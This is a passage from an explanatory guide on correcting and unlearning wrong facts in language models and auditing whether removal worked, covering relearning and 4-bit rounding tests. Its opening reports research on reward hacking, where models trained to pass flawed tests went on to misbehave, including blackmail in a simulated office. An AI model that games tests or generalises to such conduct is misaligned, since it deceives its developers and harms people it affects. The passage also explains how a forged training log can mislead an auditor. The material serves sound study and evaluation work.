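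A belief can also pass every depth test and still fail to guide what the model learns next. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied *reward hacking*, in which a model passes a flawed test without solving the task. Models that learn to do this in training can start to misbehave in other ways, such as by blackmailing someone in a simulated office. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws. They hoped that a model with this belief could learn to reward hack without starting to misbehave in other ways.

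The model adopted the belief and defended it in debate. After further training on coding problems with incorrect tests, however, it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misaligned behaviour across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models not trained on the documents. A similar message in the prompt during that training did prevent the wider misbehaviour. Documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, a connection the model didn't already have, also worked as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that synthetic documents can add a new association but do not easily override an old one, which is what correcting an error requires. Their evidence comes from one model and concerns its attitude to a kind of behaviour, so a plain fact such as a delivery day may be easier to replace.

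### Correcting the answer when someone asks

An operator can instead leave the weights alone and supply the correction each time the model answers. The simplest way is to add it to the prompt: "Harlow Paper delivers on Fridays." The correction takes effect at once, and the operator can withdraw it just as quickly. It can also change related decisions, as the system prompt did in the tests by Slocum and colleagues.

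A model corrected through its prompt may go back to its old belief. In experiments by Cao and colleagues, a correction in the prompt changed 99 to 100 per cent of direct answers on CounterFact, but at most 6 per cent of corrections survived when the question cast doubt on them. Editing the weights did not reliably prevent this. ROME's edits to GPT-2 XL survived only 36 and 7 per cent of the time in the two tests that cast doubt on them.

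Their own method, MEGA, shifts the model's internal state as it answers, whenever a detector classifies the question as being about the edited fact. Its corrections survived 97 to 100 per cent of the doubtful questions, but they often failed to carry over to questions that combined the new fact with others, where the success rate was between 7 and 45 per cent.

Another approach is to check the answer before the user sees it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the unchanged model writes a draft. A search compares the question and the draft with a list of forbidden facts, and a small LoRA module rewrites the draft if it reveals one of them. On indirect questions, which don't name the person, this method cut leaks by 69.2 per cent. A method that changed the weights cut them by 6.7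 per cent, and one that screened only the questions cut them by 11.2 per cent.

Checking the draft would catch a statement that "our paper supplier" doesn't deliver on Fridays. It could easily miss "order by Tuesday", which mentions neither Harlow nor Fridays, unless the operator had listed that advice too. The system is also designed to keep information private, and a rewrite can do that by replacing one false statement with another. To correct an error, someone would have to store the true value beside each false one and train the module to use it.

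All of these corrections work only when their conditions are met, like Laird's method of correcting a robot's decisions while keeping its old rule. They suit an urgent error, or one that the operator will remove at the next full retraining, but the error stays in the weights until then.

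## Testing whether the erasure worked

Someone who reports a successful erasure may mean that the record, the output or the cause is gone. The record is gone if no database, backup or training file on a stated list still contains it. The output is gone if the system no longer gives the wrong answer to a stated range of questions. The cause is gone if nothing the system learned from the record remains in its weights, rules or notes. A reviewer should decide which claim to test before starting, because good evidence for one may not support another.

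*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes how a model's outputs can mislead someone checking whether data was removed. A model retrained without a particular phone number may still produce it, because other numbers have taught the model what phone numbers look like. An image model could still draw Mickey Mouse even if its training data showed him only in personal photographs. A filter that suppresses an output, meanwhile, leaves the cause in the model. The filter may even need its own copy of the information, since it can't block pictures of Spiderman without recognising him, and a filter that blocks a wrong warranty period has to store that period in some form.

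Bogen and colleagues also put "gold standard" in quotation marks when they discuss retraining, because retraining removes only the records that someone has listed. A developer removing Spiderman has to decide whether to list photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. An operator removing a wrong price has to decide whether to list invoices that staff calculated from it, since a reference model trained on those invoices may repeat the error. The reviewer should therefore start by checking the list of records to be removed, called the forget set.

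### Why the weights cannot prove it

*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) showed that even a complete training log may not prove that training never used a record, because different data can produce the same weights. Such a log lists the batch of records used at each step and the resulting weights. An inspector repeats the steps and checks that the weights match the log, within a small tolerance for differences between computers. A dishonest owner can keep the old model, search for other records that would have produced nearly the same steps, and write those into the log in place of the erroneous record.

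In the fitted-line example, suppose training starts from a slope of 0 and uses one row at a time. At slope w, the gradient for a row (x, y) is x(wx − y), which is −80 for the bad row (4, 20). The row (8, 10) also gives −80, so a log that names it instead of the bad row would pass inspection. After the slope has moved to 1, the bad row gives −64 and (8, 10) gives −16, so the forger needs a different substitute, such as (8, 16), which also gives −64.

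Thudi and colleagues conclude that only the procedure can show whether unlearning took place, and that an outsider must be able to audit it. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) proves a bound of ε^((d−r)/2) on the size of the set of usable substitutes, where ε is the tolerance, d is the number of values that describe a record, and r is roughly the number of directions in which a record can change without much effect on the training step. With ε = 0.01 and d − r = 20, the bound is 10⁻²⁰. A randomly chosen record is therefore very unlikely to be a usable substitute, but the result doesn't cover data engineered to be one. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes a cryptographic proof that the owner carried out the unlearning procedure, with defences against two known ways of forging the training steps.

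The best evidence that the erroneous data no longer affects the model is a record of a retraining run that someone else can check, including its starting weights, code and data. An operator correcting an honest mistake still needs this record, despite having no reason to forge it. An operator who adjusted the old model instead of retraining can't provide one, so the reviewer has to judge from the model's behaviour.

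### Comparing with a model that never had the records

The most direct behavioural test compares the corrected model with a reference model retrained without the erroneous data. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built a widely used version, *TOFU*. They invented 200 authors, wrote 20 questions and answers about each, and fine-tuned language models on all of them. They then tried to make the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of these fictional authors. Because the fictional authors appear in no other training data, the researchers could produce a reference by fine-tuning the same original model on only the remaining authors.

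For each question about a forgotten author, they calculate a *truth ratio*:

R = average of P(false answer)^(1/length) ÷ P(true answer, reworded)^(1/length).

P is the probability that the model gives to an answer, and the exponent corrects for the answer's length in tokens. The average covers five false answers. For example, the true answer to one question is that an author writes historical fiction, and a false answer is that she writes romance. If the reworded true answer scores 0.30 and the false ones average 0.06, R is 0.2, and the model still scores what it learned well above the alternatives. An operator removing an error would use the erroneous value in place of the true answer and other wrong values in place of the false ones.

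The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the ratios from the two models. For every value r, it calculates the share of each model's ratios that are at most r, then finds the largest gap, D, between the two shares. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. Maini and colleagues treat a high p-value as successful forgetting.

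None of the four methods tested did well. When Llama-2-7B had to forget two authors, no p-value exceeded 0.01. That task has only 40 questions, so a p-value that low requires a gap of about 0.36, which is large. With more authors to forget, some models reached high p-values but had become useless for other questions.

A high p-value is weaker evidence than a low one, because it may only mean that the test had too few questions. Any gap below about 0.30 gives a p-value above 0.05 when there are 40 questions per model, but with 400 the gap must be below about 0.10 to do so. A reviewer should therefore report the gap and the number of questions as well as the p-value. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the result also changed considerably when the test used reworded answers instead of the original ones, so it is safer to use both.

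The choice of score also affects how often the comparison is right. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 30 models that had learned the TOFU facts and 30 that had not. ROUGE, a common score that counts the words an answer shares with the expected one, correctly ranked a random pair of models, one from each group, 79 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) used the same design to compare 20 scores. The truth ratio reached 94.7 per cent, and the paper's own score, which is measured inside the network, reached 97.1 per cent.

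The score requires the original model, the reference and the unlearned model. The method copies the reference's internal state at one layer into the original model and measures how far the log-probability of the forgotten answer drops. It repeats this with the unlearned model's state, then divides the second drop by the first and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The score is the average of these ratios across layers, weighted by the reference's drops. A score of 1 means that the unlearned model's state contains no more of the answer than the reference's does. Suppose the reference causes drops of 2.0 and 1.0 at two layers, and the unlearned model causes drops of 0.5 and 1.0. The ratios are 0.25 and 1, and the score is (2 × 0.25 + 1 × 1) / 3 = 0.5, so about half of the knowledge is still readable from the unlearned model's internal state.

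### When nobody can train a reference

An operator who fine-tuned a bought model may still have the copy from before the fine-tuning, which is nearly as good as a reference. The operator can also rehearse the removal by teaching a copy of the model some invented facts that resemble the error, removing them by the same procedure, and comparing the result with a copy that never learned them. This tests only the procedure, and the real error may be harder to remove if the model learned it in its main training rather than in a short fine-tuning.

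The reviewer can also ask similar questions about things the model has never encountered, an idea similar to the never-exposed agents in *AfterDeleteBench*. This shows how a model scores when it doesn't know the answers, which is often well above zero. Before Llama-2-7B had learned anything about the TOFU authors, it had a ROUGE score of 0.36 on questions about them, because its guesses shared words with the true answers. After fine-tuning, it scored 0.98. A model that had forgotten everything about them would therefore score about 0.36, and a score of 0 would suggest damage.

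Two tests described earlier can't solve this problem, because the Gaussian-noise test has to be prepared before training and membership tests may fail to detect the bad records even in the uncorrected model.

### The relearning test

A model that never shows an error may still store it in a form that a little training can restore. Researchers used to test for this by retraining the model on the erased facts and counting the steps until it could reproduce them. However, this retraining also teaches the facts afresh, and without a reference, researchers can't tell how many steps a model that had lost them would need.

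Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoid the problem by never showing the model the facts they test:

1. They collect facts that are independent, so that knowing some doesn't help in guessing the others.
2. They apply the unlearning method to all of them.
3. They train the unlearned model on four fifths of the facts, the set T.
4. They test it on the remaining fifth, the set V.

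If the facts in V return, the model can't have learned them from training on T, because nobody could work them out from T. They must still have been in the weights, and training on T undid whatever was hiding both sets.

This follows from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If unlearning removes the answer, it should be impossible to tell from the final weights which year the training data contained. This means I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where Y is the answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Measuring accuracy on V is a practical way to detect information that remains.

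The main experiments used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three collections of facts from its original training: dates of twentieth-century events, general examination questions, and questions about hazardous subjects. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain text, then trained on 628 multiple-choice questions and tested on 157 others. They tried gradient ascent combined with further training, training on wrong answers, and RMU, which disrupts the model's internal state when a text concerns the unwanted subject. Their measure is

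recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T ÷ accuracy on V of the original model after the same training.

The recovery rate was at least 88 per cent for all three methods and all three collections, with settings chosen to reduce accuracy on other material by no more than 5 per cent. Guessing inflates this figure somewhat. If the original model scored 80 per cent on four-choice questions, a recovery rate of 88 per cent would mean a score of 70.4. Guessing alone gives 25, so the unlearned model would have regained 45.4 of a possible 55 points, or 83 per cent, which means most of the information would still have been in the model.

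Two controls support this reading. A model that had never learned a set of invented birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent on V after training on T, so T taught it very little about V. Deeb and Roger also built a model in which they knew the facts were hidden, teaching it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers and then suppressing the answers by changing only the second half. Suppression cut accuracy from 98 to 35 per cent, and training on T brought it back to 83.

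The results were different for birthdays that the model had learned in a short fine-tuning. The recovery rate was still high after RMU, but after the other two methods it was below 35 per cent, not far above guessing. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, though they tested only one such dataset. If they are right, tests like TOFU overstate how well a method would remove an error learned in a model's main training.

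A low recovery rate doesn't prove removal. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on T might not uncover V. The test also can't be used for a broad ability such as programming, whose parts aren't independent. An operator with a single wrong fact can't split it into T and V, but can use the same procedure to remove it and a hundred unrelated facts from a copy of the uncorrected model. Training the copy on those hundred facts then shows whether the wrong one returns. The operator should discard the copy afterwards.

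Later papers disagree about how little training is enough to bring back forgotten content. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), unlearned models tended to recover such content after fine-tuning on harmless data that didn't include it. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that facts removed by its method, JensUn++, did not come back when the researchers trained on the retain set, or when they removed four topics one after another. Training on retained facts is a milder test than training on T because it gives the model no examples of what the method hid, but it is still worth running on any model that will be trained further.

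### Rounding the weights to 4 bits

Companies often store weights at low precision to save memory, a step called *quantization*. At 4 bits, a weight can take only 16 values, and rounding gives the same value to every weight within a range, or bin. If unlearning changed a weight too little to move it into another bin, rounding cancels the change.

Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Forgetting That Sticks*, found that typical methods changed each weight in an 8-billion-weight Llama model by around 0.000001, while the narrowest bins were about 0.00084 wide. If a weight is equally likely to be anywhere in its bin, the chance that a change δ takes it across a boundary of a bin of width Δ is

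δ/Δ = 0.000001 / 0.00084 ≈ 0.0012.

So only about 0.1 per cent of the weights, or almost ten million, end up with a different value. Each moves by a whole bin, 840 times its original change. Rounding thus replaces a tiny change in every weight with a much larger change in a small fraction of them. This calculation can't show how much of the forgotten behaviour will return, so the reviewer has to round the model and repeat the tests.

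*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) first reported the effect. Unlearned models tended to recover forgotten content at 4 bits, but at 8 bits they behaved much as they did at full precision. Sadhu and colleagues cite a recovery of up to 83 per cent from that work. An unlearned model should be compared with the original model after the same rounding, because rounding also weakens the original's recall. On a collection of news articles, rounding to 4 bits lowered the original's score for repeating text from 58.4 to 34.2. An unlearned model that scored 34 at 4 bits would therefore have recovered almost everything, but measured against the original's full-precision score, it would seem to have recovered less than 60 per cent.

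In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) tested several methods on TOFU with simulated 4-bit rounding. The table gives the accuracy of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. SalUn changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set.

| Method | Forgotten facts, full precision (%) | Forgotten facts, 4 bits (%) | Retained facts, full precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 2.8 | 26.2 | 52.1 |
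| SCRUB | 3.7 | 21.2 | 52.6 |
| Ascent combined with further training | 0.8 | 15.1 | 51.0 |
| SalUn | 1.1 | 5.1 | 54.1 |
| Negative preference optimization | 63.6 | 61.3 | 62.4 |
| DurableUn-SAF | 4.0 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ascent combined with further training caused the most forgetting at full precision, but it also had the largest relative recovery, at 19 times. SalUn's good result came from a lucky run. Over three runs with the same settings, its average at 4 bits was 10.0 per cent.

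Khan and Sohel also conclude that 8-bit rounding is harmless, because every method scored zero on the forgotten facts at 8 bits. But one of those methods, negative preference optimization, had erased little, and its model still scored 63.6 per cent at full precision. Rounding can't have made that model forget so selectively, so the zeros more likely come from a fault in the 8-bit simulation, and the earlier study is better evidence on the effect of 8-bit rounding.

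### Methods designed to survive rounding

DurableUn-SAF, Khan and Sohel's own method, raises the loss on the forget set for both the original and rounded weights. Its forgetting survives rounding to 4 bits, but its accuracy on retained facts is 4.5 per cent, compared with 52.1 per cent for gradient ascent. The model has lost almost everything it learned about the authors, so rounding can restore little.

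Sadhu and colleagues found that other methods seemed to survive rounding but had erased little beforehand, lowering accuracy on the unwanted subject by only 1.6 percentage points on average. With methods that did erase it, accuracy rose again after rounding, by up to 5 points according to the paper's abstract and 6 to 7 according to its introduction.

One proposed solution is to make larger changes to fewer weights. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, Ranjan, Kotevska and Polyzou (2026) update only the layers that respond strongly to the forget set and weakly to the retain set. They report less recovery than with competing methods at both 8 and 4 bits, but don't claim a guarantee. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also change selected feed-forward layers. They report near-complete removal, with general performance falling by 3.1 per cent on one benchmark and 1.7 per cent on another.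 Those two figures don't show how rounding affects the removal.

Sadhu and colleagues argue that choosing layers is not enough. They calculate that if all the weights may change, a limit on damage to retained knowledge allows each to move by about 0.0000022, which is 380 times less than the width of the narrowest bin. Changing only one weight in n lets each move √n times further, so moving a weight by the width of a bin requires restricting the changes to about one weight in 144,000 (n = 380²). Selected layers contain a far larger share of the weights. In their tests, a model treated with gradient ascent on three layers still regained 2.7 points at 4 bits. This conflicts with the results of Ranjan and colleagues, who used other models and tasks, and nobody has compared the two methods directly.

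The paper's own method, MANSU, picks the ten feed-forward layers that contribute most to the unwanted answers and trains within them. It then enlarges any change smaller than the narrowest bin to that bin's width. Rounding lowered the model's accuracy on the unwanted subject by a further 4.0 points instead of raising it. The paper says this is guaranteed because every changed weight rounds to a new value. However, the 4-bit format also has wider bins, and a weight in one of those can move by the narrowest bin's width and still round to the same value.

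The paper tests whether the cause has gone by measuring how much each connection in the selected layers contributes to the answer before and after unlearning, then dividing the total change by the original total. A score near 0 means the connections still work as before, and a score near 1 means they no longer do. MANSU scored 1.14, but changing the same number of randomly chosen weights scored 0.74. The paper acknowledges that a high score can therefore come from general damage.

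In *QUAIL*, Mishra and Mehreen (2026) train the model until its scores for possible answers to the forgotten questions differ from the original model's by at least half a bin width. They report that the forgetting then survives when the weights are rounded to 4 bits. They say that this margin forces the weights across bin boundaries, but it need not, because many small changes in weights can add up to a large change in the scores. Their bins are also about 320 times as wide as those of Sadhu and colleagues (0.268 against 0.00084), because Mishra and Mehreen divide the whole range of weights into 16 equal parts.

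A result for one way of rounding may not apply to another. Khan and Sohel found recovery when they rounded a separate LoRA correction, but none when they merged the correction into the main weights before rounding to 4 bits. Sadhu and colleagues did find recovery after rounding the main weights. The reviewer should therefore test the exact file that the company will release.

### When the test is wrong

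A scoring program can miss a disclosure. In one part of *AfterDeleteBench*, the prompt told the model to put the secret code in a nested field, but the program read only a top-level one, so replies that contained the exact code scored zero. A reviewer should keep the full replies and search them for the wrong value, although a search can still miss the same claim in other words.

The opposite mistake is to treat a general loss of ability as forgetting. After two rounds of unlearning, one TOFU model answered a question about an author's plans with a sentence that ended in "running running running". It didn't reveal the forgotten answer, but it couldn't have answered much else either. *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning* (2026) reports that, among 36 unlearned models that work with images and text, those with lower accuracy on the forgotten questions also agreed less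 with the retrained model on test questions, with correlations of 0.98 and 0.94 on two benchmarks. Ranking those models by how little they remembered would have put the worst matches to the retrained model first. The reviewer should first check that each model still answers unrelated questions, and exclude any that doesn't.

A model can also appear to have forgotten something because it refuses to answer. One of the TOFU methods trains the model to reply that it does not know, which changes its answers about an author but doesn't show what information it has retained. The reviewer can check for retained information by making the model choose between the wrong statement and alternatives, or by comparing the probabilities it gives them, as the truth ratio does. The reviewer should vary the order of the choices, because a model may have memorised the position of an answer, and should also vary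 the wording of the questions. Dorna and colleagues cite a study in which rewording the questions raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models tenfold.

### A worked verdict

Suppose a company's assistant has wrongly learned from a training document that Harlow Paper doesn't deliver on Fridays. The operator deletes the document and everything derived from it, then adjusts the weights with negative preference optimization. The company plans to release a 4-bit version for phones. It can't afford to train a reference model without the document, so the reviewer asks the assistant the same questions about Harlow and about invented suppliers. The answers about invented suppliers give an estimate of how a model without the error would answer.

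| Test | Result after correction | Comparison | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search databases, backups and training files | No copies | 4 before deletion | The record is gone from the places searched |
| 50 questions about Harlow, with retrieval, memory and tools off | 0 wrong; 38 replies of "I don't know" | 47 wrong before correction | The assistant no longer states the error in reply to these questions |
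| 20 two-step requests for an ordering day, with tools off and then on | 1 wrong in each set | 18 wrong before correction | The correction reaches most related advice |
| 50 forced choices between the error and its opposite | Error chosen 24 times | 26 times for invented suppliers | The refusals do not hide an obvious preference |
| Relearning: 50 questions to a copy trained on 100 other removed facts | 33 wrong | 7 wrong for invented suppliers | The procedure leaves the error recoverable |
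| The same 50 questions to the 4-bit version | 16 wrong | 45 wrong for the uncorrected model at 4 bits | The error returns in the version for release |

The last two tests show that the procedure suppressed the error without removing it, though after the first four the operator might have reported that it was gone. The company can claim at most that the record is gone from the places searched and that, at full precision, the assistant no longer states the error in reply to the 50 direct questions. The company should not release the 4-bit version.

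If the last two tests had found no wrong answers, the company could add that neither relearning nor rounding brought the error back. Even with no wrong answers to 50 independent questions, though, the true error rate could be up to about 6 per cent, and rewordings of one question are not fully independent. To claim that the cause is gone, the company would have to retrain the model without the document and anything that repeats it, and keep a training log that someone else can check.
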